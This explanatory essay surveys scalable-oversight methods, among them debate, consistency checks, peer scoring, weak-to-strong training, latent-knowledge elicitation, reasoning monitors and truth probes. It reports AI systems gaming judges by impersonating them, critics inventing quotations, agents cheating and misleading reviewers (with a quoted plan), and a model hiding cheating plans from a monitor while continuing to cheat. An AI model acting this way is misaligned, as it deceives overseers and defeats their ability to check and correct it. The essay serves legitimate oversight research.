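When nobody can supply the right answer, a judge can still compare several answers. If two AI systems disagree about whether salt water will reach the wells on the coastal town's new site, the council can tell, without knowing any hydrology, that at least one is wrong. Three methods build on this idea. In debate, AI systems argue until they reach a point small enough for a judge to settle. Consistency checks look for answers that can't all be right. Peer scoring rewards an adviser according to how its answer relates to other advisers' answers.

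### How debate works

Debate is a leading proposal for scalable oversight, the search for methods that help a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that wins. Its proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for its flaws.

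The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose the system's flood forecast comes from a calculation with 1,024 steps, and its opponent claims the result is wrong. The opponent says whether the figure halfway through is already wrong, and so which half contains the supposed mistake. The two sides then split that half the same way. After ten splits only one step remains, and the judge can check it with a pocket calculator.

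Irving and his co-authors proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of the transcript the judge has to inspect and concludes that even complex tasks may need very few human judgments.

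Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a practical example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The argument narrows to a single library call, and then to whether the installed version of the library matches its documentation. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

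Debate is especially good at exposing omissions. Nobody can go through everything the council's report might have left out, but an opponent needs only one good example to win. If the opponent points out that the report never mentions the wells, the judge can search the report to confirm this and ask a hydrologist whether salt is a real danger there. If the opponent finds nothing, the debate is much weaker evidence about whether the report is complete.

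### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't point to the error. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

For example, the AI system might divide its case that the slope is stable into 500 claims about soil and rainfall, one of which is false. Neither side can tell which one, so the opponent can only challenge a claim at random and will pick the false one in about one debate out of 500. In the others, the judge will find the challenged claim true and rule for the wrong side.

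One remedy is to make the system write out its complete argument in a form that people can check, but this gives up much of the effort that debate was supposed to save. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
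3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches something a person can judge.

In the slope example, the estimator can give each of the 500 claims a 99.8% probability of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't show that any of these figures is unreasonable. But the case for the slope needs all 500 claims to be true. With a 0.2% chance of error in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 100%, so the case fails without anyone finding the flaw.

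But some correct arguments fail too. Even if all 500 claims were true, the estimator's 99.8% would be so close to correct that the prover would gain little by challenging it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. A case based on fifty boreholes is stable if the slope would still be safe with several of them misread.

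An honest prover with a stable argument can provably win. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The estimator needs about as much computing power as its opponent. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first attempt to train language models this way in *When Debate Fails*. They gave the two roles to copies of a model with about a billion parameters and trained them on questions about long passages. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that the theory assumes strategies that training may never find. Their concern is fair, but a model this small might be unable to play the game well under any rules.

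### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In the usual version, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate under this kind of consultancy than in debates, and human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained the debaters themselves.

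Many of these experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that some of the gains may therefore have come from the debaters finding passages for the judge. The council, by contrast, can read the whole report on relocation but may not understand it well enough to spot the mistakes.

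Two more recent experiments tested people on factual claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the opposing sides.

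| Experiment | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

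Debate beat consultancy in both experiments, but the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks. These judges started below 50%, the accuracy of guessing, so a debate that only made them unsure of everything could have raised them to 50%. They were still wrong more than four times in ten. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance.

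Judges can also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive presentation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

### Experiments with AI judges

People can't judge the millions of debates that training might require, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. The results for AI judges are less consistent. In one of Carro and colleagues' set-ups, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve the verdicts.

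Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation, based on tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and then criticised it, and the weaker model judged the answer. Debate improved the judge's performance by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it was given a criticism.

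Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers that the judge would otherwise have accepted. A single critique produced nearly all of it, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but the council could test it with little effort. Before relying on a critic, it could give the critic and the judge some questions with known answers and see whether the critic does better.

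Debate might also make training safer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Google model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Well before the end of training, nearly all of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

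With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between those last two figures, but the steadiness probably matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks without known answers nobody can see accuracy falling and stop the training in time.

The critic also caused problems. In early trials it won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble instead because it was rewarded for winning. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the other side reply helped with that judge, although both sides then turned to bold type and accusations.

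Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions side by side without any debate. The model learned to fool the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one solution.

An experiment that needed less compute suggests something similar. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* generated many answers and critiques for each of 28 programming, logic and mathematics problems, then picked the ones that did best with the judge. This imitates training without changing the model. In some cases, picking answers by the judge's score alone led to less accurate answers, and adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy. Picking the most effective critiques had no measurable benefit over using ordinary ones, but with so few problems the study could have missed a small benefit.

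All of these experiments used questions with known answers because the researchers needed those answers to measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate may work differently for value judgments and other tasks without a clear answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### Answers that cannot all be right

A consistency check needs only one AI system and no debate. Suppose the council asks its adviser for the chance that the town will win a grant and gets 60%. In a separate conversation, it asks for the chance that the town won't win and gets 55%. These add up to 115% instead of 100%, so the two errors must total at least 15 percentage points, and at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more. The council knows this before the ministry decides, though it doesn't know which forecast is wrong.

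In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tested AI systems on chess, forecasting and legal judgments by comparing their answers. A chess program much stronger than any human player sometimes gave very different evaluations to equivalent positions. Someone who could never beat the program could use this inconsistency to show that it had made a mistake.

Paleka and others later measured inconsistency in forecasts by how much money a trader could make from it. If the council's adviser paid a trader 60 cents for a one-dollar bet on winning the grant and 55 cents for another on losing it, the trader would make 15 cents whatever the outcome. Forecasting systems that were more consistent by this measure also tended to be more accurate. A consistency score is therefore some evidence of how accurate a forecasting system is, even years before the events it forecasts.

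But a system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite will pass this test every time. A system with a coherent but mistaken picture of the coast will pass too. If it wrongly assumes that the sea will rise by 20 centimetres instead of 60, its forecasts for the wall, the wells and the insurers may still be fully consistent with one another.

Developers could also weaken the link between consistency and accuracy by training for consistency, because the easiest way for a model to become consistent might be to make the same mistake everywhere instead of only in some places.

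### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer scoring is meant for when people have to be paid for their answers, or AI systems trained on them, and nobody knows the right answer. Paying for agreement with the majority would encourage people to say whatever they expected others to say. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a better method, the Bayesian truth serum.

Everyone gives an answer and also predicts how many people will give each answer. An answer then scores

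ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. If 30% of people give an answer and the prediction was 20%, it scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the prediction was 40%, it scores ln(0.75), or about −0.29. Answers that are more common than expected do well, even if most people disagree with them. People also earn a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately.

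The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose either 70% or 30% of the town's residents consider the relocation fair, and everyone initially thinks the two equally likely. A resident who considers it fair should then think there is a 70% chance that the higher figure is right. She expects 58% of the town to agree with her (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%), while a resident who considers it unfair expects only 42% to call it fair. She therefore expects those who disagree with her to underestimate support for her view, which would make it more common than residents predict on average. If everyone else is honest, her expected score is about 0.07 for an honest answer and about −0.22 for a dishonest one.

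Prelec's proof assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs. It also shows only that respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly, not that their honest answers are correct. The council could use the method to learn what residents really think about the relocation, but if most of them are mistaken, the results will reflect that mistake.

A related method can sometimes find the truth. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy suggested choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If Americans are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many wrongly say yes. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so "no" gets more votes than predicted, even if most people say yes. The same could happen with the wells if a few hydrologists know about the salt and realise that most people don't. If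 nobody knows about the salt, an answer may still be more popular than predicted, but not because anyone knows the truth.

### Scoring questions that never resolve

Nobody will ever observe how the town would have fared with a higher wall, so we can't give a forecast of it an ordinary accuracy score. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately, and each forecaster's score depends on how close she comes to the other group's median forecast. Unlike scoring advice by the outcome of the chosen action, this method also covers the option the council rejected.

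The two groups can't coordinate, so the evidence should be the easiest thing for them to agree on. A forecaster who expects the others to study the flood records carefully does best by doing the same. In a test on questions whose answers later became known, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. The researchers also used it to estimate how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save, which nobody could observe directly.

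The method is weak when a forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose she has good reason to think the wall had a 40% chance of failing, but she expects the other group's median to be 10%. With a quadratic loss, she expects a penalty of (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 for an honest forecast and no penalty for saying 10%. The method therefore rewards her for predicting what skilled forecasters are likely to believe, and if she answers honestly, she has to hope they find the same evidence.

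Researchers have begun to adapt peer scoring to language models, whose advice usually comes as text. Della Penna surveys several approaches. Some score a written report by how it relates to another adviser's report. Others use later, better-informed reports in place of the truth.

Della Penna also shows that, in his model, if the council pays every adviser according to a verdict based on all the reports, the benefit of honesty shrinks exponentially as the advisers' information overlaps more. The verdict already reflects nearly everything that any one adviser knows, so there is little left to reward. Scoring each adviser against a verdict that leaves out its own report keeps the benefit steady. Della Penna stresses that this doesn't solve collusion or prevent advisers from making the same mistakes.

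### Experts who can only rule answers out

Another way to do without a complete answer key is to ask experts which answers they know are wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but can rule out heart disease.

Suppose an AI system answers many questions, each with four possible answers from four different fields. For each question, the council picks one of the fields at random and asks an expert in it whether the correct answer belongs there. When the expert says no, the council checks whether the system had chosen the answer she ruled out. She never rules out the correct answer, but on those questions she rules out any given wrong answer a third of the time, because she is equally likely to come from any of the three fields with a wrong answer. If the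 system chose the ruled-out answer on 10% of these questions, it was wrong on about 30% of them.

In general, with K possible answers, if the system avoids the ruled-out answer in a share q of cases, its accuracy is

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Ruling out one answer provides less information than giving the right one, so the council needs about 386 labels to match the precision of 100 ordinary labels at this level of accuracy.

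With this method, the council can learn how often the system is right, but not whether any particular answer is. The method also magnifies the experts' mistakes. If 5% of the answers they ruled out were correct, the system with 70% accuracy would appear to be only about 61% accurate. The method also requires a fixed list of options that includes the right answer. It could help identify which of four known processes is eroding the sea wall, but not decide what the report on relocation should have considered.

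### Ten reports that share one assumption

All of these methods depend on the answers differing when some of them are wrong. When AI systems tend to make the same errors, their answers differ less often, which leaves these methods fewer differences to use.

In debate, an opponent that shares the system's blind spots won't point them out. Suppose a critic has a 60% chance of thinking of the salty wells. Five critics whose knowledge is unrelated would all miss them only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Five copies of one critic, if they always think of the same things, would all miss them 40% of the time. Capture-recapture fails for the same reason when two reviewers overlook the same problems. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both sides, which is convenient but gives the critic much the same knowledge as the system it criticises.

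Consistency checks can't detect a mistaken belief that fits everything else the system says, and peer scoring may punish the one adviser who doesn't share it. Using a diverse group of models seems to help. When Carro and colleagues had groups of similar AI judges discuss a debate, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to adopt one. The pattern reversed in groups made up of different models.

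Agreement among many reports can hide the problem. Suppose ten AI systems assess whether the town's new site is safe. Each always approves a safe site, but also approves an unsafe one half the time. Before seeing the reports, the council considers the site equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the systems' mistakes are independent, all ten will approve an unsafe site only once in 1,024 cases, so ten approvals reduce the chance that the site is unsafe from 50% to about 0.1%.

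Now suppose that all ten rely on the same map of old mines, and there is a 10% chance that the map is wrong. If it is, all ten will approve the site even if it is unsafe. The chance of ten approvals for an unsafe site is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101

After ten approvals, the chance that the site is unsafe is 0.101/1.101, or about 9.2%. This is more than 90 times the risk the council would calculate if it thought the reports were independent. The ten approvals provide only slightly more evidence than three independent ones would. Checking the map would be much more useful than getting more approvals based on it, because even a thousand more could not bring the risk below 9%.

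The same problem can make the overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe far too confident. They give the example of ten research papers that each suggest the new AI system isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Unlike the council, which knew about the map, researchers may not know what their studies have in common. The studies can share assumptions, the AI systems that carried them out can share training data, and the people who reviewed them can share biases. Checking pairs of studies for overlaps can miss dependencies among three or more. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are unrelated in pairs, yet any two of them determine the third. The overlaps can also change suddenly. If a new AI system learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't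 would fail at the same time.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight can't combine evidence of this kind. In the original form of debate, the conclusion follows logically from smaller claims, so a judge who settles those claims also settles the conclusion. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities instead. A judge could assess all ten papers correctly and still get the overall probability wrong, because it depends on how the papers' uncertainties overlap. Some of the smaller questions are also matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how far the results of an experiment on one AI system apply to another.

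One side in a debate could point out the shared assumption. That should work for the map, since anyone can check that all ten reports cite it. It works less well when neither side has noticed the assumption, or when they disagree about how likely it is to be wrong. If the chance of a faulty map were 1% instead of 10%, the remaining risk would be about 1.1%, so the council's conclusion depends largely on someone's estimate of that chance.

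Choosing a few key studies makes the overlaps easier to understand, but the council then has to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on forecasts of related events, which would show whether they can combine overlapping evidence where the answers are known. They also suggest having a system write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found, so that people have fewer results to combine.

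### What comparison offers the council

Comparing answers helps most with omissions. If even one opponent thinks of the wells, the council can learn that they were left out and confirm it in an afternoon, but otherwise the omission stays hidden.

An opponent can also help people assess the risk of a rare disaster if they can name a possible cause. If the opponent suspects there is an old mine under a slope, engineers know where to drill. Agreement among risk estimates is much less useful, because all the models of the slope may share the same flaw.

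Reciprocal scoring can give forecasters a reason to estimate carefully how the town would have fared with the higher wall, and a debate can expose a bad assumption in their simulations. The council gets a better estimate of what the advice changed, but it still has nothing to compare that estimate with.

Long-range strategy is harder to judge because most advisers may reject a wise plan. Consistency checks can find contradictions in the forecasts behind the plan, and debate can settle some factual disputes. But if the council scores advisers by how much they agree with each other, it will favour conventional plans, whether or not they are wise.

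Comparing answers can't establish whether a value judgment is sound. It can show that the system treats rich and poor districts differently, and the Bayesian truth serum can encourage residents to say honestly whether they think the relocation was fair. If 70% of them say it was, the council will know what they think, but the other 30% can still reasonably ask why the majority's opinion should settle whether it was fair.

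## Can trust earned on checkable work carry over to the rest?

When comparing answers doesn't show which is right, the council can still test the AI system on work it can check, then rely on the system for work it can't, as people do with doctors and engineers. It could have the system forecast the costs of a hundred finished projects, look for mistakes planted in old reports and predict next winter's flood levels. If the system did well on all of these, the council would have some reason to trust its advice on relocating the district.

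Trusting an AI system's thirty-year strategy because it has forecast costs well is a bigger step than trusting its next cost forecast. It assumes generalisation, meaning that whatever made the system reliable on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked.

### Outputs and the process behind them

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also distinguishes between checking an output and checking its source, which he calls the process. He uses the term to cover both the system and how developers created it. Most real evaluation examines both the output and the process.

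We often have good evidence about how human colleagues work, and can usually tell that they are trying to do good research and not just to please whoever reviews it. Carlsmith points out that this evidence may be harder to get for AI systems, so people may have to examine an AI's output more closely than a colleague's.

Evidence about the process matters most where outputs are hard to judge. Carlsmith treats it as evidence about generalisation, or how a system that behaves well where we can check it will behave where we can't. Experiments on the system's behaviour and tools for looking inside it can both help to answer this question.

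How much must be taken on trust depends on the kind of work. Some work has a score, such as the error of a cost forecast. Ordinary science has no single score, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people think and argue but never get to see the answer. Whether relocation was fair to the families is a question of this kind. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of judging such work, so he hopes to automate empirical research first and use the extra labour to improve evaluation methods before relying on AI systems for much of the conceptual work.

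A developer might earn trust faster by training a system to imitate an engineer the council already trusts. If the system, trained on enough of her work, behaved like her even where nobody could check, the council could trust it about as far as it trusts her. Carlsmith considers it a very open question whether this would work. The system would also share her blind spots.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

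To study generalisation, researchers need questions that the supervisor can't judge reliably but the experimenter can. One way is to have non-experts supervise work that experts later mark. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the AI system's training data cutoff, so the experimenter knows the result but the system doesn't.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as the supervisor. Their weak-to-strong experiments had four steps:

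1. Train a small model, the weak teacher, on questions with correct answers.
2. Let the teacher answer a new set of questions, some of which it gets wrong.
3. Train a larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's answers.
4. Score the student on further questions, and compare it with an identical model trained on correct answers.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

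If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as the model trained on correct answers.

When GPT-4 was trained with the researchers' best method and a teacher at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it did about as well on language tasks as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and far better than its teacher. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

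A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot about the subject, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the student may ignore them, since no simple rule would reproduce them. But if the teacher always accepts reports written in a confident tone, the student can learn to do the same. People's mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks are systematic, so a student is more likely to learn them.

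*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that in earlier work, models trained by weak teachers still performed worse than models trained on correct answers. Its method uses a model's internal activations to estimate which of the teacher's answers to trust.

### AI systems that improve other AI systems

In April 2026, AI agents at Anthropic closed most of that gap on one task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

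The agents' methods carried over only partly. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model in commercial use, the score rose by half a point, which is too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out enough of what the model knew.

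In a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known failures in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it and saw how the benchmark scores changed.

The agents' scores improved for all ten failures. Scores also improved on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures those researchers had worked on, but the comparison favoured the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing results.

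Several different tests seem to have been necessary, because optimising for a single benchmark didn't give a result that generalised. The tests could also miss side effects. For all ten failures, the winning methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the capability check, because it rejected only drops too large to be due to chance.

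All of this depended on benchmarks, and the town has none for judging thirty-year plans. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could measure success on them, and they warn that the results may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise.

### Nobody can score the final step

Suppose system A gives the answer that the evidence best supports, and system B gives the answer that reviewers are most likely to accept. Both give the right answer whenever reviewers can recognise it. If the council initially thinks it is equally likely to have either system, a thousand perfect scores give it no reason to favour one over the other, because both would have earned them. The systems differ only on questions that reviewers can't judge, and the council has no scores for those. This is a realistic concern because training on reviewers' approval tends to leave the mistakes they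 miss uncorrected.

In weak-to-strong experiments, the experimenter knows where the weaker teacher model goes wrong, so she can check whether the stronger student model repeats its mistakes. To trust the student on work she can't check, she has to assume that a student that ignored a small model's mistakes about chat preferences would also ignore people's mistakes about coastal strategy.

Bowkis and colleagues describe this as the problem of validating a training proxy, an easier task that stands in for the true one. For example, a developer who wants a system that can design experiments to show whether another model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look similar, and learning one could well help with the other. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the system may only have learned to predict the results of bad tests.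 To find out, the developer would have to score the experiments it designs, which nobody could do in the first place.

Success on unfamiliar questions doesn't establish that a method can be trusted on work no one can check, either. On the mathematics task, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common of several proposed answers was often correct. On the programming task, they ran the code. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well on harder questions outside the training set, although they hadn't solved the problem of learning from a weak teacher. The researchers could recognise the shortcuts because they knew how they had built the tasks.

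Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to make AI systems good at uncheckable ones too. They could cite writing, which models do well although no formula defines good prose. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it from ordinary feedback. The models' skill at writing is therefore weak evidence about how they will do on tasks where people's judgment is systematically wrong.

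### Predicting what will carry over

A good theory of generalisation could justify extending trust from tasks we can check to tasks we can't. Astronomers accept an estimate of the temperature at the centre of the Sun, which they can't measure directly, because the same physics correctly predicts many things they can measure. Similarly, researchers might learn to predict, before each experiment, how training on one task will change performance on another. If their predictions held across hundreds of tasks with known answers, it would be reasonable to give some weight to their predictions about tasks without known answers.

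Current knowledge is much patchier than that. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines training models to reason with imperfect feedback. Some earlier studies found that random or incorrect rewards could work as well as correct ones. But techniques that succeeded with one family of models often failed with others, and long training on unverified rewards derived from a model's own outputs could make its performance collapse. The paper's own experiments link success to how the training reward levels off and to whether the model had first learned from worked examples of reasoning. These clues are useful, but they are far from enough to support a prediction about town planning.

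Even a complete theory would predict only how the system will weigh the families' losses against the savings, not whether that weighting is right.

### Small steps between models

The other reply is to avoid large steps. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that people need only an AI that does research about as well as they do, and whose work they can still read and understand. It can then help make its successors safe, so people don't have to work out how to supervise a system far more capable than themselves. Leike expects many small improvements to lead to such an AI, so developers can adapt their safeguards along the way.

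Chen and colleagues tried one such step by using a slightly weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 on a general index of capability, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in automated audits of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. They didn't test whether such gains would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

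Risks can accumulate over many small steps. If each new model has an independent 1% chance of passing an assessment with an unnoticed flaw, the chance that this happens at least once in twenty generations is 18%. If the chance is 5% each time, it rises to 64%. A flawed model might also assess its successor badly, which could raise the later risks.

Leike acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. He thinks automated research could still succeed, for example by trying many ideas and having the models replicate the most interesting results. A reader commenting under his essay objects that judgment isn't a separate part of research that can be checked on its own. A model that writes a program for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. Many of these choices won't matter,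 but a reviewer who tests only whether the program runs will miss the ones that do.

Small steps also help only when the problem is the supervisor's lack of skill, because they keep the supervisor's ability close to the system's. They don't supply an answer that nobody has. Sonnet 5 is nearly as capable as Opus 4.8, but neither can observe how the town would have fared behind a higher wall.

### What the model knows

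Systems A and B may have the same knowledge and differ only in what they report. If people could read that knowledge directly, they could tell the systems apart without scoring any answers. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021, calling it *eliciting latent knowledge*.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses as its main example an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, and a thief could fool them by placing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system may have detected that the diamond is gone, so the owners want to train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" truthfully.

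The owners can reward correct answers whenever they can check them, but two kinds of system would earn the full reward. One reports what it knows about the diamond, while the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases the owners can't tell which answer to reward. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many training strategies and found a possible way for each to fail. Chen and colleagues still listed the problem among the hard-to-supervise tasks in August 2026.

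The same difficulty could arise with the town's wells. Suppose the system's internal model of the coast includes salt water moving towards the new site, but its report describes the groundwater as the council's engineers would. Every fact the engineers can check will be correct, but the report will omit the danger.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is the simplest way to look for hidden knowledge or motives, and it sometimes works very well.

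Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read everything their agents wrote, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model, hoping for a lucky score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight attempts, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer who approved each method. In one of these, it planned training data that resembled a forbidden benchmark and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". A reviewer who saw only the finished proposal would have had to guess at that motive.

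The researchers add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Reasoning may also reveal little when a harmful act takes no planning. A system that needs twenty steps to mislead the council will probably write some of them down, but it can leave one sentence out of a report without any visible reasoning.

Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to stop mentioning such plans but kept cheating. Monitoring also depends on each new model reasoning in a way people can follow. OpenAI has said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, became harder to monitor. If the council's system moved to a new model, a monitor that had worked well on the old one would need testing again.

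### Probes for truth and dishonesty

Other methods examine the model's activations instead of its written reasoning. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns activations into a score, for example one that indicates whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers can fit a probe to easy statements, such as comparisons between two numbers, and then apply it to hard ones.

They can also fit one without knowing any answers. A method that Burns and others published in 2022 pairs each statement with its denial. Let p be the probe's score for the statement and q its score for the denial, both between 0 and 1. The method looks for a probe that makes the following as small as possible over many pairs:

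(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The total is small only if the two scores add up to about 1 and one of them is near 0, as they should if one statement is true and the other false. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 give a total of 0.0025, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Properties other than truth also fit this pattern. If the mayor agrees with a statement, she presumably disagrees with its denial, so a probe that tracked the mayor's opinions would fit equally well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how often probes and related methods track another property instead of truth.

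Researchers gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On political statements, nearly all the methods followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the question asked about correctness.

When at least 99% of the computer commands available for training were harmless, most methods were poor at recognising malicious ones. The exception was a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers. Its training on this easy task carried over to the hard one, but less well in the smaller of two models. Given one harmless and one malicious sequence of commands, the probe ranked them correctly 87% of the time in the larger model and 67% in the smaller one.

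The result most relevant to value judgments came from a mixture of mathematics problems and political claims about how things ought to be. Every method was about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics, although claims with no agreed answer should ideally get middling scores. A probe might therefore give "relocation is fair" a high score without detecting anything that the council should treat as a fact.

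These experiments didn't cover every available method, and they used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which answered without writing out any reasoning. Canavan and colleagues also warn that where nobody knows the right answers, people may not notice that a method is failing until something goes badly wrong.

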